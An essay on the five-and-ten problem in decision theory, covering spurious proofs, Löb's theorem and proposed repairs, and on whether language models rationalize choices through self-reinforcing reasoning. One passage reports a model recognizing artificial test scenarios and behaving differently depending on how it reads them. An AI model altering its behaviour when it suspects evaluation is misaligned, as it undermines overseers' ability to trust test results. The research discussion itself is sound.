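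Slepnev argued that this agent would not mislead itself. If it could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that taking the action would pay a million dollars, or any other amount, because a false condition implies anything. It would then take the action, making the statement it had first proved false. This can't happen if the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements.

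A reader's comment described how the idea could fail if the agent relied on estimated probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5. The agent's faulty module assigns 99% to "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and 99% to "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, which makes the second statement true. The first is also true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Anyone who graded the module on the truth of its statements would therefore find no errors.

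Benja Fallenstein first noticed that agents of this kind can fall for spurious proofs, as Slepnev reports in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). UDT stands for updateless decision theory, in which an agent evaluates an action by what would follow if its decision algorithm produced that action. In Slepnev's example, an agent receives a proof from another program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The other program searches for a proof that the agent gets 5 if it takes action 1 and at most 5 if it doesn't. If such a proof exists, the agent receives it and takes action 1, which makes the statement true, so by Löb's theorem the proof does exist.

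The agent in this example accepts only valid mathematics, but the program that selects its proofs controls its actions. Slepnev adds that this can happen without anyone intending it. A designer might reasonably make an agent look first at actions that are likely to have short proofs, and so lead it to a spurious one. If the other actions yielded 0 after a long calculation, a spurious proof would even lead the agent to the correct choice, action 1.

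Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013), worked out which kinds of agent are vulnerable. An agent that maximizes its payoff has to compare all its actions, including those it won't take, so it can be misled. A *satisficer* accepts any action that it can prove will meet a fixed target, such as getting at least $7. It is safe because it relies only on a statement about what happens if it takes that action, and it then does take it. However, it may settle for much less than it could get, and someone has to choose a suitable target.

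Real agents can seldom prove that an action is the best one available, so Fallenstein also considers a *meliorizer*, which has a fallback action and leaves it only when it can prove that some other action is better. This agent can still fail, because its proof requires a claim about what the abandoned fallback would have paid. If the fallback is the 10, the agent can prove that the 10 pays only 1 and then take the 5. The program in *Embedded Agency* has the same structure.

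*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that know the order in which they look for proofs. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs and records the first one it can prove the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Benson-Tilsen simplifies the analysis by giving the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given sentence is provable.

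Suppose the first payoff the agent tests is 0 for taking the 10 and 5 for taking the 5. If the system could prove that the agent won't take the 10, it could also prove that taking the 10 yields 0. The agent would then record 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, and would take the 5. So if the system could prove that the agent won't take the 10, the agent wouldn't take it, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. If the first payoff the agent tests for the 10 is instead 10, it records the correct payoff and takes the 10.

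Benson-Tilsen proves a general rule for predicting what such agents do. For the two bills, with ties going to the 10, the rule implies that the agent takes the 5 exactly when the first payoff it tests for the 10 is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tests for the 5. The order in which the agent tests payoffs, a seemingly trivial detail of the program, therefore determines whether it gets $5 or $10. The derivation also requires information about that order, which lets the system infer from the existence of a proof that the agent will find it before a conflicting one.

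### The same difficulty with probabilities

Most theories of rational choice use probabilities instead of proofs. An agent might calculate the expected value of taking the 10 by averaging the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability given that the agent takes the 10:

expected value of taking 10 = sum over payoffs *u* of *u* × P(U = *u* and A = 10) / P(A = 10).

If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, P(A = 10) is zero. The probability that it takes the 10 and gets any particular payoff is also zero, so each payoff's probability conditional on taking the 10 is 0/0, and the expected value of taking the 10 is undefined. The agent has no false belief about the 10, but it can't compare the expected values of the two actions.

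No real agent is ever certain of what it will do, since its hardware might fail. This uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but it doesn't make the result sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose a damaged agent would go on to lose 100, while a healthy one that went right would gain 10. The agent then values going right at −100, because it expects to go right only if it is damaged. If it goes left for this reason, it repeats the mistake of the agent that takes the 5.

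Learning from experience may not correct such a valuation. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows this for agents that use a logical inductor, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. A trader who starts with most of the money can bet that the agent gets 5 if it takes the 5 and nothing if it takes the 10. The agent follows the market prices and takes the 5, so the first bet is accurate, and the market cancels the second because its condition was not met. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round.

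### Repairs and what they cost

The best-known fix, which Benson-Tilsen credits to Vladimir Nesov, adds a step before the agent compares payoffs. The agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if it can, it takes that action at once. Researchers call this *playing chicken with the universe*.

The rule works because a sound system can never trigger it. If the system proved that the agent would not take the 10, the agent would take the 10 and the proof would be false, so no such proof exists. The system also can't prove that taking the 10 yields 0. It can prove from the universe program that taking the 10 yields 10, and the two results together would imply that the agent does not take the 10, which the system can't prove. The only payoff it can prove for the 10 is therefore the correct one.

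Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with this repair, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own program would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. In one framework, an agent that takes any action to which it assigns probability zero may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal, a positive amount smaller than every ordinary positive number.

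Testing the highest payoffs first has the same effect without an explicit rule. If the agent could prove that it would not take the 5, it could prove that the 5 yields the best possible payoff, and so would have a reason to take it. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for this class of agents, testing the best possible payoff first for every action is the only search order that guarantees the best result when the designer knows just the available actions and the possible payoffs. The class is narrow, and Benson-Tilsen offers the result only as slight evidence that every intelligent agent has to limit its self-knowledge.

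Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), found that this method fails when used to evaluate another program. Suppose a program can choose High, Medium or Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1, and always chooses Low. The evaluator looks for an action that provably yields 3. If it considers Medium first, it can prove that Medium yields 3, because the program provably never chooses Medium and anything follows from a false condition. It then identifies Medium as the best action. The method is safe only when an agent applies it to itself, since only then would a proof that the agent won't take an action affect what the agent does.

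Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a case where such an agent reasons incorrectly even about itself. The agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge and 0 if it stays. But if it crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Hardly anyone doubts that arithmetic is consistent, so crossing seems the right choice.

The agent does not cross. Suppose the system can prove that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, so it must also have proved a better payoff for crossing. These two payoffs contradict each other, so the system can prove that the agent does not cross. By tracing the program, the system can also prove that the agent does cross. Arithmetic is then inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does yield −10. A proof of "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" would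 therefore make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is provable, so the agent does not cross.

For agents that learn, the corresponding fix is to take every action occasionally at random, which researchers call *epsilon-exploration*. In Garrabrant's market, the trader's bet that the 10 pays nothing would then sometimes be settled, and the trader would lose money. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary decisions. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do, which closely resembles playing chicken.

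Exploration is dangerous if a single bad action would be disastrous. It can also be misleading, because an action may have different effects when it is random than when it is habitual. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can judge character extremely well. A single unpredictable theft might go unpunished, so exploration would make stealing look profitable, even though the interviewer would not hire someone who stole as a matter of policy.

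In Garrabrant's version with the two bills, a predictor knows exactly as much as the agent does, and the agent gets a much larger reward if the predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor can't foresee the random choices the agent makes when it explores, so those choices don't affect the predictions, and taking the 10 during exploration always earns more than taking the 5. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 almost every time, the predictor comes to expect this, and the agent loses the larger reward.

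Using proof length to separate genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones has not worked well either. Slepnev showed that the spurious proof can be shorter, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* later gave a case where a more careful proposal from Garrabrant fails.

### Is the logical "if" just the wrong tool?

Perhaps the mistake is simple, and the problem shows only that the logical "if" can't express counterfactuals. "If the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is true in logic but false as a counterfactual. An agent that asked what *would* happen if it took the 10 would see that it would get 10.

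Causal decision theory already offers a way to do this. It represents the situation as a network of causes and effects, disconnects the agent's action from its normal causes, sets the action directly and traces the consequences. If the action is set to 10, the payoff is 10, whatever the agent knows about itself. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes a similar method, in which the agent considers altered copies of itself that each take a particular action in this decision. Benson-Tilsen also acknowledges that an agent could evaluate its options correctly by considering what other programs would get in its place.

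This objection is right for the two bills. The agent doesn't need a theorem about itself, and any of these methods gives it $10. Researchers kept using the logical "if" because they also wanted agents that could handle problems involving copies of themselves, where the causal method has a drawback.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other program cooperates. The causal method holds *p* fixed while it varies the agent's own action, so that

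value of cooperating = 2*p*

value of defecting = 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1.

Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so both programs defect and each gets 1. But the outcomes with 3 and 0 are impossible, because identical programs must do the same thing. An agent that uses the logical "if" can prove that it gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. It doesn't have to locate its copy, since the proof already accounts for the copy.

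How much this matters depends on whether it is rational to defect against an identical copy. Many decision theorists hold that it is, since neither player's action causes the other's. On their view, the causal method gives the right answer in both problems and there is little left to solve. But Soares and Fallenstein think an agent that predictably gets 1 when it could have got 2 has not found its best action.

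Those who agree with them need another kind of counterfactual, one that changes the output of the decision algorithm everywhere it runs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a network that includes algorithms as well as physical causes, but no one had a general method for building it. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even when it is written in another programming language, and work out how a change in its output affects programs that only resemble it, such as an opponent that copies its action 80% of the time. The altered situation is also logically impossible, because a fixed program with a fixed input has only one possible output. People do seem able to reason about some impossibilities. They can discuss how internet security would fail if certain hard mathematical problems were easy, and the discussion would still make sense after someone proved those problems hard. But there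 was no formal account of which conclusions such reasoning permits.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes a separate notion of counterfactual as an "easy" way to get across the troll's bridge. It removes the spurious proof, but someone still has to specify where the counterfactuals come from. The objection is right about what is wrong with the agent, but it doesn't provide a replacement that works in every case.

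Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show that it is hard to define what an untaken action would have led to, even in a fully known world where the agent only has to choose the larger sum. They don't expect future machines to struggle with this particular choice. The problem looks easy from the outside because the person describing it has already separated the agent from its surroundings and can put a different agent in its place.

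People can make this choice without a formal definition. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may find it hard to imagine taking the $5 and conclude that they would do so only if they were blind. This prediction is absurd but harmless, because it only makes the worse option look worse. The agent in the puzzle makes its absurd prediction about the $10, which makes the better option look bad.

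## Does rationalizing a choice repeat the five-and-ten error?

Rationalizing a choice is related to the five-and-ten error but is not the same. When a language model argues for an option because it is going to choose it, the choice and the argument can support each other, much as they do in the five-and-ten problem, but only if the argument affects the choice. Even then, the model rarely does everything the formal agent does.

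A forum post, *demons from the 5 and 10verse*, makes a similar comparison with human rationalization. In its version, someone who could take either $5 or $10 assumes there must be a valid reason to take the $5 and looks for it. Perhaps the $10 is counterfeit, or the offer is a trap. Anyone who searches long enough will find a reason that seems convincing. They take the $5, feel clever, and rely on the same reason next time.

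A commenter objected that the puzzle has nothing to do with how people rationalize. The formal agent goes wrong through Löb's theorem, which is unintuitive, and the commenter was sure nobody had ever taken $5 over $10 because of such a mistake. Another commenter pointed out that the choice looks silly only because everyone knows that 10 is more than 5. If the options are A and B, and the agent doesn't know their values in advance, the reasoning "I always choose the better option, so this one must be better" supports whichever option the agent supposes it will choose.

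The objection is right that neither people nor language models normally choose by searching for proofs about themselves. But a different mechanism could still produce an error with the same structure. No published work seems to address whether this happens in language models, so the four conditions below are a newly proposed test.

### Four conditions

The agent in the puzzle makes its mistake in four steps:

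1. It represents a fact about its own action.
2. It derives a ranking of its options from that fact.
3. It acts on the ranking.
4. Its action removes the chance to correct the ranking.

The ranking here is the proved statement that the agent gets $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. Each condition matters. If the agent had no fact about its own action, or inferred nothing from it, it would compare $5 with $10. If it didn't act on its ranking, it would still get $10 despite its odd belief. And if something corrected the ranking, it would lose $5 once and then stop making the mistake.

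### Does a model reason from its own choice?

Researchers can often predict a model's answer by probing its activations before it reasons. However, the probe may be detecting the model's belief about which option is correct, rather than a forecast of what the model will do. A model that believes B is correct, argues for B and answers B may be wrong or biased, but it hasn't made the five-and-ten error, because it hasn't inferred anything from its own action.

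*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a forum post, argues that models do learn to predict their own actions, because training rewards them for anticipating what users expect of them, and this is easier for a model that represents itself. The post defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor believes it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because believing it leads to grabbing the glass, whereas believing "the sun will rise" doesn't affect the sunrise. If a pre-committed answer is a self-fulfilling belief of this kind, models meet the first condition very often.

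The post's main evidence is weaker than that. In tests by Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified a scenario as artificial, then behaved differently depending on whether it treated the scenario as a puzzle or a trap. This suggests that the model responds to what it infers the experimenters want, but doesn't show that it forecasts its own next action.

The condition clearly holds when the choice is already in the text. When GPT-4 invented a factorization of 9677, it could read its earlier denial that the number is prime. But GPT-4 had already made that denial, whereas the formal agent reasons about an action it has yet to take.

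There is less evidence that models derive a ranking from such facts. When researchers steered Qwen3-4B into setting the volume for a user who wanted a song, it gave reasons about the request and the available tool and didn't mention its own coming decision. This difference may protect models from the five-and-ten agent's mistake. In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Demski explains that the choice is easy for anyone who thinks only about external consequences, and that the trouble starts when formal reasoners treat themselves as just another part of the world. Most written reasoning by language models is about external consequences.

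A model could still make the inference without writing it down. Some models rated an option higher after choosing it, and Gemma stopped favoring its earlier answers when the prompt attributed them to another model. These results suggest that authorship affects how models rank options. But a learned habit of staying consistent could also explain them, without the model judging its own choices to be good.

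### Three ways that a leaning, an argument and an answer can be connected

Whether a model acts on its ranking depends on what its written reasoning does. There are three main possibilities:

| Structure | What causes what | Result of replacing the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Open reasoning | The question shapes the reasoning, which fixes the answer | The answer can change |
| Idle reasoning | An early leaning produces both the reasoning and the answer | The answer stays the same |
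| Self-reinforcing reasoning | An early leaning shapes the reasoning, which fixes the answer | The answer can change |

Only self-reinforcing reasoning contains a loop like the one in the puzzle, where the proof makes the agent take the 5, and taking the 5 makes the proved statement true. In self-reinforcing reasoning, a slight leaning towards A makes the model more likely to write a sentence in favour of A. The model then reads that sentence as part of its input, which strengthens the leaning and makes another such sentence more likely. Idle reasoning has no such loop because the argument never affects the choice, and open reasoning has none because no early leaning affects the argument.

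Even so, the model's loop needs a leaning to start it, while the formal agent gets its proof through Löb's theorem without any prior preference for the 5. The formal agent is also certain to take the 5, whereas the model's leaning only makes an answer more likely, and its reasoning sometimes leads it to a different one.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tried to find out which structures models use. They tested five ordinary language models and five reasoning models on six tasks in arithmetic, mathematics and logic. In one test, they put random content into a model's reasoning and checked whether its accuracy fell. In another, they kept the reasoning fixed and added a remark to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. If only the change to the reasoning had an effect, they classified the result as a causal chain, which they consider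 ideal. If only the remark had an effect, they called it a common cause, which corresponds to idle reasoning. An earlier paper, *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024), defines a common cause more strictly, requiring the reasoning and the answer to be independent once the instruction is given.

The same model could have different causal structures on different tasks. When GPT-4 added nine-digit numbers, random reasoning lowered its accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.4%, but a misleading remark lowered it to 82.6%. When it multiplied three-digit numbers, random reasoning lowered its accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0%, but the remark did not lower it. Fu and colleagues found a causal chain in 9 of 30 model-task combinations for ordinary models and 19 of 30 for reasoning models.

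These figures can't show how common open reasoning is, because a causal chain in this sense can also be self-reinforcing. If a remark makes a model lean towards a wrong answer, and this then distorts its reasoning, a test that keeps the reasoning fixed will miss the effect. The rates also depend on which text researchers replace. For reasoning models, Fu and colleagues treated the long private thinking and the shorter explanation after it as separate. Replacing R1's thinking with random thinking lowered its accuracy on multiplication by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing its explanation with a random one lowered it by about 34. R1 may have needed the thinking to write the explanation, then taken the answer from the explanation alone.

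To separate open from self-reinforcing reasoning, researchers have to change the leaning, let the model write freely, and check whether the new text affects the answer. Two earlier experiments came close to this test. In one, models wrote reasoning after reading a professor's opinion, and that reasoning made the professor's answer more likely even when researchers attached it to a question without the opinion. In the other, steering induced more than twice as many tool calls when Qwen3-4B reasoned first as when it answered directly. Both results suggest that self-reinforcing reasoning is possible, but because researchers supplied the leaning each time, the results don't show how often it arises on its own.

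The other two structures also seem to occur. When Qwen3-4B picked a tool from a list, its forced answer almost never changed, which suggests idle reasoning. On some puzzles, a probe found no trace of the answer beforehand, but the model then solved nearly all of them, so its reasoning was probably open.

### How a model can count the same evidence twice

Self-reinforcing reasoning can make a model too confident even if every sentence it writes is reasonable. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6, and will write a case for A nine times out of ten whether or not A is right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is right once the model has written the case is

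(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6.

The model's argument is not evidence for A, because the model was just as likely to write it if A was wrong. The probability that A is right should therefore stay at 0.6.

Now suppose the model treats what it has written as an independent argument, of a kind that is nine times likelier to appear if A is right. The odds on A rise from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, so the probability becomes

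13.5 / (13.5 + 1) ≈ 0.93.

The model has counted the same evidence twice, first in its leaning toward an answer and again in the argument that leaning produced, so it is now 93% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time.

With open reasoning, 0.93 could be the correct result. If the model would write a case for A 90% of the time when A is right and only 10% of the time when A is wrong, the case is strong evidence for A. The text might be identical if the model had chosen A before reasoning. The probability of the model writing it when A is wrong would be different, but a reader can't see that in the text.

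Real arguments probably fall in between, because a false answer is usually harder to defend. If the model would argue for A 90% of the time when A is right and 70% of the time when A is wrong, the probability that A is right should rise slightly, to 0.66. Checking the argument can also provide new evidence. Multiplying 13 by 745 shows that GPT-4's factorization of 9677 is wrong, even if the model would have given a factorization regardless.

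### Do models' beliefs move in a predictable direction?

The same example suggests a way to detect double counting. With open reasoning, the model sometimes writes a case for A and moves to 0.93, and sometimes writes a case for B and drops to 0.14. It would write the case for A 58% of the time, so its average final probability is

0.58 × 0.93 + 0.42 × 0.14 ≈ 0.6,

which is where it started. A model that counts evidence twice writes the case for A 90% of the time whatever the truth is, and its average becomes

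0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.14 ≈ 0.85.

Someone who knew only that this model started at 0.6 could predict that it would become more confident. A rational reasoner's changes in confidence are not predictable in this way, because it would already have made any change it could foresee. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models have this property. They used six models and three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model, GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and estimated how strongly it supported a conclusion. The researchers then fitted a line to the results:

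change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant.

The score is the slope *M*, which should be zero for a rational reasoner and is positive if higher starting beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones.

With chain-of-thought reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and kind of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. An instruction to think critically lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072. Forecasts tended to be less accurate where the score was further from zero.

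The effect in each step is small. At a score of 0.1, a gap of 20 percentage points between two starting beliefs grows by 2 points. The double-counting model above would move from 0.6 to 0.85 on average, and from 0.4 to 0.15 if it leaned the other way, which gives a score of about 2.5. But these scores are for single steps, and if the score stayed at 0.1, the gap would be about 2.6 times as large after ten steps.

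A positive score could also occur without double counting if a model begins cautiously and only later states how confident it had been all along. Random errors by the judge are a less likely explanation, because they would tend to lower the score. If the judge rates a starting belief too high by accident, the next rating will probably be lower. He and colleagues included R1 but did not systematically study models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, so their results may not hold for current reasoning models.

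### Can anything correct the ranking?

The formal agent never finds out what taking the $10 would have paid. Whether a language model is in the same position depends on the task. An exam question has a correct answer whichever option the model picks, so training that rewards correct answers will penalize a wrong one however well the model defends it. But if a model recommends one of two job applicants, the employer sees only how the hired applicant performs. If that applicant is adequate, the recommendation looks sound, even if the other would have been much better. This is the closest parallel to the formal agent, which expects $5, gets $5 and notices nothing wrong.

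Language models choose partly at random, so a model that usually prefers A will sometimes pick B. This resembles the exploration researchers propose for formal agents, but randomness is useful only if someone learns from the results. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, a reader suggested that an agent might avoid the error if it were slightly uncertain about its own action. Garrabrant replied that the agent must sometimes take the 10, and that uncertainty alone would make things worse because it would be unjustified. Similarly, a model that recommends the other applicant one time in ten will not improve unless someone records what happens and uses it in training.

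In Garrabrant's example, a hostile trader can trick a logical inductor repeatedly. The market cancels bets about the action that the agent doesn't take, so the inductor loses nothing each time. A commenter on *demons from the 5 and 10verse* thought that logical inductors had already solved the problem, because their losses are bounded and a trader therefore couldn't keep tricking them. But that bound doesn't limit a trick that causes no losses.

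Rationalizations are often easier to correct than the agent's ranking because they contain falsehoods. One steered model claimed that Lionel Messi plays basketball, which anyone can look up. The agent's statement about the 10 is true in classical logic, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

Other rationalizations use only true statements. A model that rejects an applicant as too senior may be right about the applicant's experience, but it mistakenly counts against them what it would have counted in someone else's favor. This argument resembles the five-and-ten agent's reasoning more closely than an invented fact does, because in both cases every statement is true and the ranking is still wrong.

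### When a choice is good evidence

The inference "this is the chosen option, so it is probably better" is sometimes sound. Suppose a doctor who picks the better of two drugs 80% of the time chooses drug A. A colleague who knows this record but hasn't seen the patient might start with a 50% probability that A is better, and should now raise it to 80%. The choice is new evidence for the colleague because it reflects test results the colleague has not seen.

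The doctor has already used those results. She chose A because they made her 80% confident in it. If she now reasons that she is usually right, and takes her own choice as further evidence, her odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1 and her confidence to 94%. She could repeat the argument and reach 98% without learning anything new about the patient.

But if she finds her note a year later and has forgotten the test results, she can rely on her earlier choice just as a colleague would. Likewise, a model might be justified in keeping an answer it can still see after the software has removed the reasoning behind it. An early leaning can also be good evidence if it draws on something that the written reasoning does not, such as a vague memory of a fact from training. The model should then count the leaning once, and give extra weight only to arguments that it would have been less likely to write if the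 leaning were wrong.

### Can a decision create a reason?

According to the bootstrapping objection, raised by the philosopher Michael Bratman, intending to do something isn't in itself a reason to do it. If it were, people could give themselves a reason for any act, however foolish, just by deciding on it. Someone with no good reason to quit their job would acquire one by deciding to quit, which seems absurd.

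Philosophers disagree about how far this goes. Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, describes three positions. Schroeder and Korsgaard hold that intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means to it. Scanlon and Chang think intentions do this only when several options are good enough and none is clearly best. Bratman and Broome reject both views because of the bootstrapping objection. Brunero defends a new version of the objection against both views. Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, argues that every version fails.

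An intention may give someone a reason to act without being evidence that the chosen option was better. Suppose a traveller can't decide between two equally good islands. The traveller has to settle on one, and reopening the question every morning would spoil the holiday. Booking a room on one island also gives the traveller a practical reason to go there, but it is no evidence that this island has the better beaches.

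The same distinction applies to language models. Writing half of a program one way changes a model's situation and may give it a good reason to finish it that way, because starting again would take time and could introduce new errors. But guessing a city's latitude changes nothing about the city, so no theory of intention can justify the model becoming more confident in its guess.

### Predicting a choice while making it

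The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi would stop the inference earlier, because they argue that people deciding what to do should not assign any probabilities to their own options. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes this strong thesis from a weaker one, which only rules out probabilities of zero and one.

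Spohn's argument relies on the common practice of measuring a person's probabilities by the bets they would accept. Someone who pays 10 for a bet that returns 13 should think the chance of winning is at least 77%. They should also be happy to pay 1 for a bet on the same event that returns 2, which requires a chance of only 50%.

This breaks down if the bet is on one's own action. Suppose a person values option A at 8 and option B at 10. If they buy the first bet on A, they can choose A and end up with 8 + 3 = 11, which is better than B, so they accept it. With the second bet, choosing A would give them only 8 + 1 = 9, so they refuse it. They accept the bet with worse odds and refuse the one with better odds because their decision depends only on how much they gain by making A happen. We therefore can't infer from their bets how likely they think A is.

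Levi adds that if people had probabilities for their own options, they would have nothing to decide. Suppose someone prefers A to B and can bet on choosing A. They can guarantee a win, so they should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. If their bets measure their beliefs, they are certain that they will choose A. B is then no longer a real possibility for them, so a theory of rational choice has no options to compare. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi accepts that people could have such probabilities without contradiction, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

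Critics reply that these arguments show only that bets are a poor way to measure such beliefs. Rabinowicz points out that someone may have had good evidence yesterday about what they would choose today, and it is strange to say that they must give up the prediction when they still remember that evidence. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rebuts many of the arguments for the thesis and suggests several uses for these probabilities. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, describes the thesis in terms of evidence, as the claim that it is irrational for a person deliberating to take account of predictions about what they will do.

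Jim Joyce, another critic, argues in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) that beliefs about one's own actions are essential to deliberation. On this account, a person becomes more confident that they will choose A as A looks better to them. The belief needs no outside evidence, because it helps make itself true. Yet Joyce also holds that reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy. To avoid it, a person must not use an action's probability to calculate the value of any action.

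*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) argues that the two sides disagree mostly about words. Frank Ramsey, who first developed the betting approach in the 1920s, wrote that a person deciding what to do is not trying to discover whether a statement about their action is true, because they have the power to make it true or false. Joyce makes much the same point by calling a person's belief about what they will do self-fulfilling. Both would let a person who is still deciding disregard evidence about what they are likely to do.

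The critics seem right that people can predict their own choices. Someone reading a menu may well know that they usually order the soup. But Levi and Spohn are right that this knowledge should not make the soup more attractive, and Joyce agrees. Levi and Spohn would therefore prevent the five-and-ten error by rejecting the prediction itself, while Joyce would accept the prediction but reject any ranking derived from it.

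The repairs for formal agents follow similar lines. Playing chicken with the universe ensures that the agent can't prove it won't take an action, which comes close to Levi's demand that every option remain a serious possibility. Causal decision theory follows Joyce in valuing an action regardless of how likely it is. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a forum post, suggests that for an agent that models itself well enough, predicting an action and deciding on it are the same thing. If so, a self-fulfilling prediction is harmless when the agent predicts an action because it looks better, but in the five-and-ten problem the 5 looks better because the agent predicts that it will take it.

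Joyce's remedy suits language models better than Levi's, because a model can't easily avoid having a leaning when it starts to reason. Under Joyce's remedy, the model would have to keep that leaning from adding weight to its own arguments. Reading the leaning with a probe wouldn't show whether the model can do this. Liu and Price imagine a person whose phone assistant, Siri, constantly estimates what they will do next. The person and the phone together have probabilities for the person's choices, even if the person alone has none. A probe is like the phone, since it can predict a model's answer even if the model hasn't predicted it.

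Before the model reasons, researchers could tell it which option a probe predicts it will choose, and measure whether this raises its confidence in that option. For comparison, they could instead give it a forecast of the answer of another, equally accurate model. That forecast should have some effect, because the other model may have information that this one lacks. A forecast of the model's own answer should have almost none, because the model already has whatever evidence produced its leaning. If the forecast of its own answer raised its confidence as much or more, the model would be treating the fact that it will choose an option as a reason to think the option better.
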